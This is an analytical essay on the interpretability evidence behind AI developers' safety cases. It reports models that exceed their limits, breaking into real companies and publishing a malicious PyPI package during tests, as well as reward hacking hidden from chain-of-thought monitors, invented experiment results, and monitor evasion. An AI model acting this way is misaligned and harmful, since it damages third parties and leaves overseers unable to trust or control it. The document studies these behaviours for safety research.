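Nanda and Mowshowitz are partly answering different questions. Mowshowitz gives a rule for developers whose models people will rely on, and Nanda defends experiments that might show when the rule has exceptions. The September study supports Nanda to the extent that it showed researchers can measure and change the proportions in which Yudkowsky's two effects occur. It does much less to answer Mowshowitz, who is concerned about capable models under heavy optimisation, where a developer might not learn until late that a detector had stopped working.

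Penalising the deception a detector catches early in training might steer training away from deceptive models altogether. A sophisticated deceiver could fool the detector, but training may only reach sophisticated deception by way of clumsy deception, which the detector can catch. The counterargument is that training for capability keeps producing new variants of bad behaviour, and the penalty removes only those the detector catches, so after enough rounds the variants that remain are the ones it misses. Which outcome occurs presumably depends on how often a variant arises that the detector can't see, and nobody has measured that for frontier models.

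Goodfire, whose investment in this area had drawn some of the criticism Nanda was answering, proposes a different method called intentional design. It would use interpretability to predict what a model will generalise from a piece of training data, then intervene to change what the model learns. This could avoid some of the pressure on the model to evade a detector, since training need not penalise bad thoughts after they appear. But the method depends on how well researchers understand the parts they are choosing between, and the model can still learn the unwanted lesson through any part they misread or leave out.

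### When training acts on written reasoning

The clearest recent case of training spoiling a source of evidence involved written reasoning instead of activations. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) analyses a small run, not part of any production model, in which training acted directly on the model's chain of thought. The relevant passage, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), concerns reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

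During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring process, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so training on the reasoning is the likely cause.

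If the 26% increase is in the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and silent ones rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who searched only the chain of thought could have concluded that the model was improving.

The frozen probes failed in much the same way, since the score improved while the behaviour continued. But a model may easily avoid certain words if it can do the relevant reasoning without writing it down. Activations carry out the computation itself, so removing every trace of a concept the model still uses should be harder. This is a reason to expect probes to remain more reliable than written reasoning under training, though the frozen-probe result means a developer can't assume this of any one probe.

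Training can also act on written reasoning by mistake. Anthropic reported in its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) that an error had let the code that assigns rewards see the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error affected only computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also occurred with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how far it changed the final Mythos model's reasoning.

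Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that accidentally training against a model's chain of thought (CoT) can make deliberate misbehaviour look like an honest mistake. Later models may also inherit the distorted reasoning style if developers train them on earlier models' transcripts. Redwood adds that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on readable reasoning, which limits the damage to its claims.

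### Keeping a test informative

The basic safeguard is to keep some tests out of training, as Amodei proposed for interpretability as a whole. Anthropic says it does not train directly against its audits or against the monitors it uses in training and deployment. Apart from the reward-code error, it reports one exception to its rule against training on chain-of-thought or activation monitoring: it screened some fine-tuning data from earlier models using filters that had access to the chain of thought. It still acts on what the audits and monitors find, so their results influence training indirectly. It acknowledges that frequent adjustments in response to an evaluation can cause overfitting even if the evaluation never enters the training data.

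To limit this, Anthropic separates the evidence into layers. It uses the outer layer, audits and monitoring, to discover problems. When researchers find one, they build a simple, separate test that reproduces it and develop their repair against that test. The data for the repair comes from a third source. If audits and monitoring then no longer detect the problem, the improvement must have carried over between quite different situations.

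Anthropic also tries to find the cause of a subtle problem before fixing it. When a model refused too many requests about AI safety research, the company traced the refusals to stylistic features of the prompts and an imbalance between two kinds of training data. It corrected the imbalance without training on any safety research requests. Fixing blackmail behaviour took several months. The company has deliberately not tried to fix some behaviours, such as whistleblowing, because it has not done the necessary analysis.

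In early internal use, Mythos Preview took actions such as gaining access it should not have had, so Anthropic added training environments that penalised such actions. It wrote these environments without checking them against its evaluations. It also gave no reward in them for completing the task, because that might have taught the model to do the same things more covertly. Anthropic concludes that the model is unlikely to have overfitted to its alignment evaluations. That seems reasonable as a judgement about what Anthropic did deliberately, but the reward-code error shows that keeping training separate from the evaluations also depends on the software working correctly.

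A test that stays out of training can still become less reliable if people consult it too often. When Anthropic tested its training monitor against deliberate evasion, no single attempt brought a reliably detected reward hack below the threshold for a severe issue, but repeated attempts with feedback succeeded for about 40% of these hacks. Anthropic does not train against the monitor, so it considers the test with repeated attempts unrealistically hard.

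Developers therefore need to record every test result they look at, including failures, along with the model version and what they changed afterwards. Without this record, nobody can tell which row of the earlier table applies. A developer who plans for five attempts can also set a stricter standard in advance. Each attempt would have to catch about 95.6% of flawed models, instead of 80%, to keep a flawed model's chance of passing at least once at 20%.

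Another safeguard is to finish with a detector that was not used in the earlier rounds. In the example where repairs never work, 67% of flawed models pass within five attempts. If a new test with independent errors also misses 20% of flawed models, only about 13% of them pass both. The chance that a passing model is misaligned then falls from 7.0% to about 1.5%. Retraining a probe on the same labelled examples would give much less protection, because the new probe could learn the same accidental cues as the old one.

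The fresh detector works this well only once. If it flags the model and the developer repairs the model again, rerunning the same detector starts a new series of attempts. Judging the new repair properly requires another unused test.

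## How developers use internal evidence when they release models

Anthropic has published a good deal about how it turns mixed test results into a decision about releasing a model, including what its researchers found in the models' activations. It issues a system card with each major model and also writes risk reports, which estimate how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe through misaligned behaviour. The table shows how it rated that risk during 2026.

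| Month | Model | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June | Claude Mythos 5 | Very low |
| August | Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model | Low |
| September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Low |

The rating changed from "very low" to "low" in August. Anthropic attributed the change to its uncertainty after a series of cybersecurity incidents. Its researchers had learned about the incidents from transcripts, not activations.

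### The releases up to Opus 5

In testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic used access to the model's internals to make a behavioural test more reliable. It steered the model against evaluation awareness, meaning recognition that it was being tested, but still based its assessment on the model's behaviour.

Anthropic later suppressed evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview too, and the model did worse on some alignment measures. It therefore seems to have behaved well in tests partly because it recognised them as tests. The size of the effect is hard to interpret, because steering can make behaviour worse for unrelated reasons. The steering may also have missed some of the ways the model represents being tested, in which case even the worse scores were too favourable.

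The researchers also looked for concealment. According to hugobowne's summary of the system card in *Section 4a*, their tools regularly found representations of rule violation, concealment and strategic manipulation while Mythos Preview was breaking rules, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of them. In one case, an early version exploited a flaw to gain extra privileges and designed its code to delete itself afterwards. In another, it came across an answer it should not have seen and widened its confidence interval to look less suspicious. Once somebody has noticed such behaviour, activations are useful for judging whether it was deliberate.

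Before making Mythos Preview available in its own agentic tools, Anthropic set aside 24 hours for alignment testing. Staff from its alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about 12 assessments in parallel. They found no coherent misaligned goals but missed the most concerning behaviours. In its April report on the model, Anthropic said it would have to make faster progress on mitigations to keep the risk low.

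In June, Anthropic's public case for the alignment of Mythos 5 rested on behavioural evidence. The alignment paragraph of its release announcement cites an automated assessment in which misaligned behaviour was low and similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. The system card (Anthropic, 2026) rated the alignment risk as very low, although its executive summary said "low" until a correction on 25 June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, reported no new concerning alignment properties. Anthropic's staff identified the first three cybersecurity incidents on the same day.

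Anthropic went ahead with all of these releases. The internal findings helped its researchers interpret the models' behaviour, but the published ratings did not depend on those findings.

### The Fable 5.1 analysis, step by step

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are a single model with two sets of safeguards. Section 6.6.1 of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, dated 1 September, describes a white-box analysis that follows the same procedure as the one for Opus 5:

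1. Behavioural monitoring flags transcripts as concerning. Most of these came from an early snapshot of the model, and so did all the activations in the published analysis.
2. An investigator based on Claude reads each transcript with the help of a natural language autoencoder. It looks for places where the model's internal state differs from what the model wrote, or goes beyond what its behaviour shows.
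3. Claude groups the findings into patterns, and people review the groups.
4. Each pattern gets a rating from one to five for how much the decoded internal state reveals about the model's motives.

Anthropic describes ten patterns. In some, the model appeared to recognise an evaluation without mentioning it and behaved well. In others, it appeared to think the environment was fake and it was being tested, but took the forbidden action anyway, so evaluation awareness does not always improve a model's score. Other patterns included leaving out a caveat that the model seemed to consider important, treating an action as approved by the user when it was not, and reasoning at length about a harmful action after apparently deciding to take it.

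In one example, a user in a simulated conversation became heavily dependent on the model over many months. The model handled this well, declining to make major decisions for the user and pointing them towards a therapist and people in their life. The conversation never mentioned grading, but the autoencoder's descriptions included "reward-model scoring example". Much later, the model's reasoning briefly raised the possibility that the scenario was a role-play or a consistency test. This gives some support to reading the descriptions as a sign that the model represented the conversation as a test, though they may also have reflected the conversation's artificial style.

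The other example is more convincing. In a chat without any tools for running code, the model wrote two strategies for a game's computer opponent and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". The tool's descriptions at those tokens included the statement that the model "never actually ran it in the session" and described it as inventing the experiment. The transcript alone proves that the claim was false, since the model could not have run anything, and the descriptions add evidence that the model represented it as false. The strength of that evidence depends partly on how often the tool describes honest reports of experiments as inventions, and the section gives examples but no such rates.

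Anthropic concludes that the patterns match those in earlier models and that none indicates significant misalignment. In its August risk report, Anthropic counts a computation as misaligned if a fully informed, reasonable person would find it clearly objectionable and it could influence the output. Knowingly inventing test results seems to meet that definition, so the conclusion must be a judgement about severity.

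The design helps explain conduct that already looks bad, but it is poorly suited to finding a model that hides its intentions behind good conduct, because the investigator sees only transcripts that the monitoring has flagged and so can't catch what the monitoring misses. Suppose the monitoring flags 30% of misaligned models and the investigator recognises the problem in 80% of those. Together they expose 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%. If the investigator instead examined every model independently of the monitoring, and a detection by either one were enough, they would miss only 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% and expose the other 86%. Anthropic has a practical reason for the narrower design, since the autoencoder takes a lot of compute to run.

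Later training may have removed the patterns or made them harder to read, and activations from an early snapshot can't show which. The human reviewers also relied on Claude to find and group the discrepancies. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 grades bad transcripts more leniently when told that Claude wrote them, but only by 0.1 points out of 10, so this is a small worry here.

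The analysis appears in the card's section on the reliability of the alignment assessment. The assessment relies mainly on about 720 automated investigations per model and on monitoring of internal use. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, Mythos 5.1 worked around broken permission checks or safety classifiers, or launched other agents with permission checks disabled. Anthropic, which released the model, also reported that it showed slightly more misaligned behaviour overall than Opus 5 but less than Mythos 5, and that alignment risk was now "low".

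### Three break-ins and the first explanation

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

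The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a secret, the "flag". According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in environments built by an outside partner, Irregular, had given it access.

Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It attacked the company's systems in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. It wrote in its reasoning that the company was real. When an internal research model's target machine shut down on schedule, the model scanned about 9,000 others and broke into a real company's application. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

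Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that worries Anthropic most. A document in the exercise suggested that the target would install a Python package with a particular name, so the model set out to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Registering with PyPI required an email address, and the model first tried to buy a phone number to get one, trying credentials for online payment services and looking for cryptocurrency. It eventually found a disposable email provider that PyPI had not blocked. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but by then 15 outside systems had installed it. A security company's scanner leaked its credentials when it installed the package, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the company's live database.

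Early in the run, Mythos 5 had noticed that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". At the next step, it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack and not okay, then talked itself into thinking the internet was simulated. When security scanners began installing the package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

In its July account, Anthropic largely accepted that this reasoning reflected what Claude believed. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told they were offline and arguably had reasonable grounds to think the targets were simulated. But it also said that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed.

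By 31 August, Anthropic had changed its view. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names two alignment failures, motivated reasoning and recklessness. It leaves open whether the models knowingly disregarded signs that their surroundings were real, and lists interpretability among the methods for finding out.

### The September reassessment

On 9 September, Anthropic published the full analysis and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. It concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been willing to risk harm to complete a narrow task. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Its first search had missed the transcripts of this incident, which staff came across while assembling material for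 METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case of similar severity.

Most of the case for biased reasoning comes from black-box experiments. The researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident on its own and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real, whereas the model had clearly labelled only about 1% as real during the incident. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but the context of the run led it to interpret the evidence differently.

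The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. The share of answers admitting this peaked at about 88% just after the model committed to uploading the package, but was close to zero by the time it published the package. The model admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when the question was presented as a private note that its operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it switched to complete certainty that there was none in 56% of cases, and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

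Anthropic tested what drove the behaviour by editing the transcript and letting the model continue from there, a method it calls resampling. When the edit gave stronger evidence that the environment was real, just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of runs, the same as without the edit. It stopped uploading by the original route only when the transcript stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the upload in 22% of runs.

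Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of runs when a reminder to stay within the exercise was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns had followed the reminder. Anthropic suspects that this tendency to continue what it was doing also contributed to the biased reading of evidence.

The other models differed. A separate copy of the internal research model judged 66% of the evidence to be real, compared with 31% during the run. Its decision to stop was also lucky. When the researchers replayed up to ten further actions from that point, it stopped only 5.5% of the time. Opus 4.7 accepted that its target was real but assumed it had permission to attack. It engaged the target 67 to 69% of the time, and evidence that the company was real barely changed this. A banner saying that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to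 zero. The researchers could therefore establish, without looking inside the model, that the important belief for Opus 4.7 was whether it had permission, not whether the target was real.

### What the activations added

The behavioural experiments did not show whether the models' statements were sincere, since a model can be biased and still mean what it writes. Anthropic looked for a mismatch between the models' statements and their internal activations using natural language autoencoders and a template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word in a large body of text. The table shows the main results.

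| What the researchers looked for | How often they found it | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Template lens: words such as "probably" while Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated | 11.6% of token positions | 8.2% in a matched control |
| Autoencoder: "this is real" while Mythos 5's reasoning referred to a simulation | 44 of 234 actions (19%) | None reported |
| Autoencoder: signs of rationalising when Mythos 5 said its actions were harmless | 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) | None reported |
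| Autoencoder: signs of rationalising when the internal model said it would not attack a real target but carried on | 10 of 210 answers (5%) | No reliable signal in answers where it chose to stop |

Anthropic calls the Mythos 5 results inconclusive on their own but weakly suggestive that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. That is about as much as the results support. The template lens has a proper control, but the difference is only 3.4 percentage points.

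The 19% is less impressive once one reads the descriptions. In one of them, the model had just confirmed that "a real Stripe Checkout page" had loaded. Mythos 5 was in fact on the real internet, and "real" in such a sentence may only mean that the page worked. Running the autoencoder on exercises that were simulated would help settle this. If "this is real" appeared in a similar share of actions there, the 19% would not be evidence of hidden doubts.

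Anthropic offers an innocent explanation for the signs of rationalising. A model that writes out an argument for continuing is literally "building a justification for continuing", so the tool may simply have described the text. For the internal research model, the researchers looked for the same signs in answers where it had acknowledged that the targets were real and stopped, and found none they considered reliable. This is the right kind of comparison, but it may rest on only a few answers. The model said in 225 answers that it would not attack a real target and carried on in 210 of them, which leaves 15. If the researchers used only those 15, they would have had about a 48% chance of finding no signs even if the signs were equally common whether the model stopped or continued.

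After the research model established that its internet access was real, it kept constructing reasons to proceed, and the autoencoder's descriptions during this period consistently referred to rationalisation. Apart from that point, the white-box analysis of the model's reasoning during the run found no sign that it was withholding doubts. Anthropic also found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

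Removing the internal evidence would therefore leave the two main findings, biased reasoning and recklessness, almost unchanged. The activations added a reason to take seriously a worse possibility, that the models were at some level aware of what they were disregarding. Anthropic says that in practice it trusts the chain of thought and the answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. This is reasonable while the alternative is a tool whose output includes made-up details and a lens that returns scores for single words, though it is odd because the investigation was partly about whether the models' statements were honest.

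The investigation also exposed a failure that better internal tools might not have prevented. Anthropic's pre-release audits of Mythos 5 had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. When the company later built such a test, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. An automated auditor was trying to provoke these actions, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce. They still suggest that a test like this could have found the behaviour before release. White-box analysis of the transcripts Anthropic had at the time could have missed it, as the behavioural tests did, because nothing in those tests triggered it.

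Anthropic had, however, seen a small warning sign in the behavioural tests. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with and one without early versions of training environments that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The version without them did slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company is now reasonably confident that removing the environments was a mistake, and says it will not accept this sort of compromise when training more powerful models.

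### When absence of evidence counts

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, published on 14 August, covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report's argument about misalignment is the most explicit attempt so far to draw a conclusion about risk from a lack of bad findings.

A guide posted on the forum LessWrong, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, sets out the structure. The report considers eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. They include underperforming on safety research, hiding backdoors in code for later models to use, poisoning later models' training data, and copying itself out of the company. Naturally arising misalignment can be known or unknown. If unknown, it may be pervasive, appearing across a broad range of inputs, or context-dependent,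 appearing only in particular circumstances. The expected harm from each type is a product of three terms:

risk = (probability that it occurs) × (expected harm if it occurs) × (share of the harm that nobody prevents)

| Type of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known | High, since it has been observed | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | Not given | Somewhat low |
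| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm judged low overall | Covered by the same judgement | Low |

The formula is true by definition, so the conclusion depends entirely on the entries. For unknown misalignment, most of the support comes from the report's Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. By this Anthropic means the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. If a model can't plan or act against its overseers without leaving signs, finding no signs is good evidence that it isn't doing so.

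Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned. Monitoring exposes 95% of misaligned models without strong covert capabilities, but only 10% of those that have them. If 5% of misaligned models have such capabilities, monitoring misses about 9% of misaligned models overall, and finding nothing lowers the 10% chance to about 1%. If half of them do, it misses about 48%, and the chance falls only to 5%. (Both figures ignore false alarms.)

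The relevant share is the share among misaligned models. If an aligned model is poor at hiding things, that is weak evidence about how well a misaligned one would hide them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) makes a similar objection about evaluation awareness, which he thinks undermines the tests much more if one assumes the model is dangerously misaligned.

The evidence for Claim 1 comes largely from capability tests. Models do badly when they have to reason without writing, keep things out of their chain of thought, disguise their actions, or misbehave only selectively. Anthropic (2025) made a similar argument based on weak deception capabilities in its earlier pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4. But Mowshowitz points out that a model with strong covert capabilities could recognise these tests and do badly on purpose.

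White-box evidence could help here, because the activations of a model that was deliberately failing a test of concealment might reveal that it had recognised the test or was holding back. Mowshowitz briefly says that the evidence from natural language autoencoders gives some reassurance on this point. In the February report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic had likewise given interpretability one subsection under one of its claims. White-box results are therefore a small part of the argument directly, but they support Claim 1, and Anthropic acknowledges that several other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. It also lists the possibility that it has misjudged covert capabilities among its concerns.

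### A test of the argument

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic did not notice its models' break-ins until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. An organisation that had overlooked three real intrusions had weak grounds for taking reassurance from finding nothing else. Although the report excluded cybersecurity as a separate category of catastrophe, and most of the incidents happened in an outside partner's environment with little monitoring, its argument still depends on Anthropic noticing problems when they occur.

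In September, Anthropic tested this more directly by running part of the monitoring described in the August report on the transcripts of the three main incidents. The monitor is a copy of Opus 4.8 that reads the model's reasoning and actions, with a second stage to filter out false alarms. It would have caught the incidents involving Opus 4.7 and the internal research model, though probably the latter only because the model had stated the harm explicitly. In the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, and Anthropic concludes that the monitor would probably have missed the incident. The model had repeatedly stated that the environment was simulated, which led the monitor to classify the actions as harmless. When the researchers removed the chain of thought, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

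Claim 1 does not cover the problem this result raises for the August argument. Anthropic found no attempt by Mythos 5 to conceal its actions, so the incident involved no covert capability in the report's sense. The monitor failed because the model's reasoning was persuasive but wrong. Even if Claim 1 is entirely true, the absence of alarms could still be weak evidence of safety. Anthropic's newer live monitors reliably catch such behaviour, and the cybersecurity classifiers on its public models would have blocked all three incidents, but neither was running at the time.

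Later measurements also make Claim 1 somewhat harder to defend. In LinuxArena, an agent works on a real Linux machine and tries to complete a harmful side task without making a monitor suspicious. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about 13% of attempts with extended reasoning and about 22% without it. Both rates were the highest for any model Anthropic had released. Anthropic had used an automated search to find prompts that made the model stealthier, so the rates measure what it can do with such prompts rather than what it tends to do. The card describes the model's ability to control its written reasoning and complete covert tasks as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

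Another test supports Claim 1. A model could evade pre-release testing by misbehaving so rarely that a few thousand trials would probably not catch it. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to take a certain action 1% of the time. Without a random string in the prompt or instructions for generating one, it never took the action in 4,000 attempts. It evidently has difficulty acting at a low, chosen rate without such help.

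In LinuxArena, however, with extended reasoning turned off and a prompt limiting it to one short sentence per turn, Mythos 5.1 still completed the harmful side task in about half of its attempts, whether or not the monitor noticed. It did so more often than any comparison model under similar limits. Each gain in the ability to act without written reasoning weakens the behavioural support for Claim 1 and makes it depend more on white-box evidence. Judging by the September investigation, that evidence is not yet strong enough to support the claim.

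### What OpenAI and Google publish

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with cards from OpenAI and Google. According to the analysis, Anthropic gives more information about how models compare and about whether test questions had leaked into training. Outsiders cannot reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, but similar practices are common across the industry. The comparison concerns benchmarks, and a company can be open about those without revealing anything about a model's internals.

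OpenAI has disclosed problems with monitoring written reasoning in GPT-6 Astra, and Google has disclosed such problems in its small Gemini training run. These disclosures help readers decide how far to trust what a model writes. With its autoencoder analyses, Anthropic tries to provide direct evidence of what a released model represents but doesn't write down, which the disclosures don't provide.

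The investigations of the summer's two big incidents also differed in this way. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in worked mainly from transcripts, whereas Anthropic's researchers also had activations from their own models.

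## Who can check the evidence and what decisions it can support

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is an early safety case about misalignment, written as practice for obligations that Anthropic might face later. Claude Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold that would have made the report count under the company's own rules, but the report shows the kind of argument that Anthropic (2025) expected to need for models that did. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* describes a team that had spent more than two years on safety cases, some for hypothetical models. The team's focus changed dramatically when it worked with a real model and had to establish exactly what interpretability evidence was available.

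### The skeleton of a case built on internals

Suppose a company wants a model to run its research computers overnight with nobody checking. The company's top claim might be that, in this use and with the stated safeguards, the model has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of pursuing a goal its developers would reject. If the case for that claim relies mainly on evidence from the model's internals, it needs four sub-claims.

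| Sub-claim | Evidence it needs | Findings that would defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Validity: the readings track misalignment | Predictions made in advance, interventions that change behaviour as predicted, and correct readings on cases that separate deceit from role-play | The tool does as well on a model with scrambled weights, or it flags honest fiction |
| Sensitivity: the examination would have caught a misaligned model | Blind trials on many flawed models, built in different ways and partly by outsiders | Auditors repeatedly miss planted flaws, or an approved model causes a serious incident |
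| Coverage: the examination took in enough of the computation and of the situations the model will meet | Behaviour reproduced from the explanation alone, and a search for untested triggers | The unexplained remainder affects important decisions, or a new kind of task brings out conduct that no test had |
| Stability: the result still holds when the model is in use | A log of every reading and repair, a fresh final test, and a new examination after each update | Someone trained the model on the readings, or changed the weights afterwards |

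The case needs all four sub-claims to be true. If each has a 95% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81%, which leaves about a 19% chance that the argument is broken. If a broken argument gives no information about the model, a 10% prior chance of misalignment stays at 10% in those cases. This alone adds nearly 2 percentage points to the overall risk of misalignment. A better tool can't make up for doubt about whether it measures the right thing, so to get that contribution below 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 99.975% confidence in each sub-claim.

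Developers can reduce this burden by also relying on other safeguards. Two of the eight main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) are about whether something would prevent the harm if a model were misaligned.

### How the required strength rises with the stakes

Let p be the chance that the model is misaligned, B the benefit of going ahead if it is aligned, and L the loss if it is not. Going ahead is worthwhile on average when (1 − p)B > pL, which means p must be below B / (B + L). That limit is 10% if the loss would be nine times the benefit, and 1 in 10,000 if the loss would be 9,999 times the benefit.

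| Decision | Cost of a wrong reading | Internal evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flag a transcript for review | A few wasted minutes, or one bad transcript left unread | A detector that does clearly better than picking at random |
| Explain an incident | Developers repair the wrong thing | A causal test on that incident |
| Delay a release | Some weeks of lost time | An alarming reading that a second method supports |
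| Release a model with monitoring and limited permissions | Other safeguards have to catch the misconduct | Known sensitivity on realistic flaws, and behavioural evidence that agrees |
| Drop a safeguard, such as human review of the model's code | Misconduct gets through that the safeguard would have stopped | All four sub-claims, for the conduct that the safeguard covers |
| Give a model power that nobody can take back | Nobody can correct the mistake | All four, with a confidence that nobody yet knows how to demonstrate |

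A weak detector can be useful for the first of these decisions. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 transcripts contain misconduct, and that a probe catches half of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Reviewers who read the 1,049 flagged transcripts would find 50 with misconduct, or about 1 in 21, compared with 1 in 1,000 if they picked transcripts at random. The same probe would be a poor basis for dropping a safeguard, because it misses half the misconduct.

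Current tools can support the first three decisions, at least in favourable cases. They can contribute to the fourth, as they have at Anthropic, but nobody has measured their sensitivity to realistic flaws well enough to justify relying on them alone. They cannot support the last two.

### Evidence that people will act on

An alarming reading of a model's internals has to persuade someone with the power to withdraw the model. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that readings alone are unlikely to do this. In its example, a component trained to report honestly what a model's actions will lead to reports that a proposed action would have very bad consequences, and that this is unlikely to be an accident. But people cannot see how the action would do harm, even after someone explains it. According to the essay, decision-makers would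 probably not take costly measures on this basis, even if the method had excellent theoretical and experimental support. The same would apply to a deception probe that fired more often when the model had a fake opportunity to escape.

Redwood still sees several uses for internal methods. The main one is to uncover behaviour that people can understand, for instance by finding an input on which the model does something plainly terrible. Investigators would have to show that they had not searched too hard, because enough optimisation might make any model look misaligned. Internal readings can also support one interpretation of an act people have already seen, such as an attempt to sabotage safety research. Finally, decoded malign reasoning that would not persuade people on its own might do so if it also predicts what the model does.

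Some responses don't require convincing everyone. Employees who trust the reading can tighten their own precautions, and a company can commit in advance to act if a specified detector fires. The essay also suggests a binding contract that would work as a bet between people who are more worried about misalignment and people who are less worried. Advance commitments seem the most promising, because people would debate the detector's merits before they knew whom the result would inconvenience.

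One reader replied that interpretability researchers could take the essay as a challenge to explain themselves better, so that the right people understand why a suspicious probe reading is alarming. Another agreed with the argument and wanted more work on demonstrations and on reaching organisations. A third questioned the hope, expressed in the essay, for detectors robust enough to "be iterated against", because training against a detector may only teach a model to evade it.

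Better explanations would help, but the reading of a model's internals also has to be right, and decision-makers currently have good reasons to doubt that it is. Anthropic's reassessment of its cybersecurity incidents fits Redwood's view, since the company changed its account mainly because of behavioural experiments.

Redwood's argument is about alarms, but people need less persuading to accept a clean result, since they usually want to go ahead anyway. There is a risk that a company will demand visible misconduct before it acts on an alarm, but accept a clean result without asking for any evidence from the model's behavior.

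A finding that nothing is wrong is harder for an outsider to check than a finding of a problem. If a developer reports that a feature for concealment became active just before a model deleted a log, a reviewer can ask for the prompt, run it again, suppress the feature and see whether the model still deletes the log. If the developer reports that nothing suspicious was active, the reviewer has no event to reproduce. The reviewer can repeat the whole examination, but will miss the same things if the tools and prompts are the same.

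Reviewers can, however, test the examination itself by planting a flaw in a copy of the model and having the developer's auditors examine the copy without knowing what the flaw is, or whether there is one. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) made a related recommendation, that Anthropic measure its monitors against model organisms or incidents that people had identified. To plant a flaw independently, reviewers need either the model's weights or permission to fine-tune it, and outside reviewers rarely have either.

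*Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) proposes building models that outsiders can check more easily. The models would keep unalterable logs linking each decision to the circuits behind it. Certification bodies could repeat a standard set of interventions on every new version to confirm that its circuits still behaved the same way. This would make part of a clean result reproducible. But frontier developers would have to change their architectures, and auditors would still need to know that the chosen circuits were the important ones. The paper also warns of "explanation theater", compelling accounts that fail under scrutiny and could give auditors false confidence.

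### When the investigator is a relative

Claude did much of the white-box analysis of Claude Fable 5.1 and also reviewed the risk assessment in a section of the August 2026 risk report. Using Claude is practical because no human team could read so many transcripts. But a model from the same family may share the blind spots of the model it examines, or be lenient towards it.

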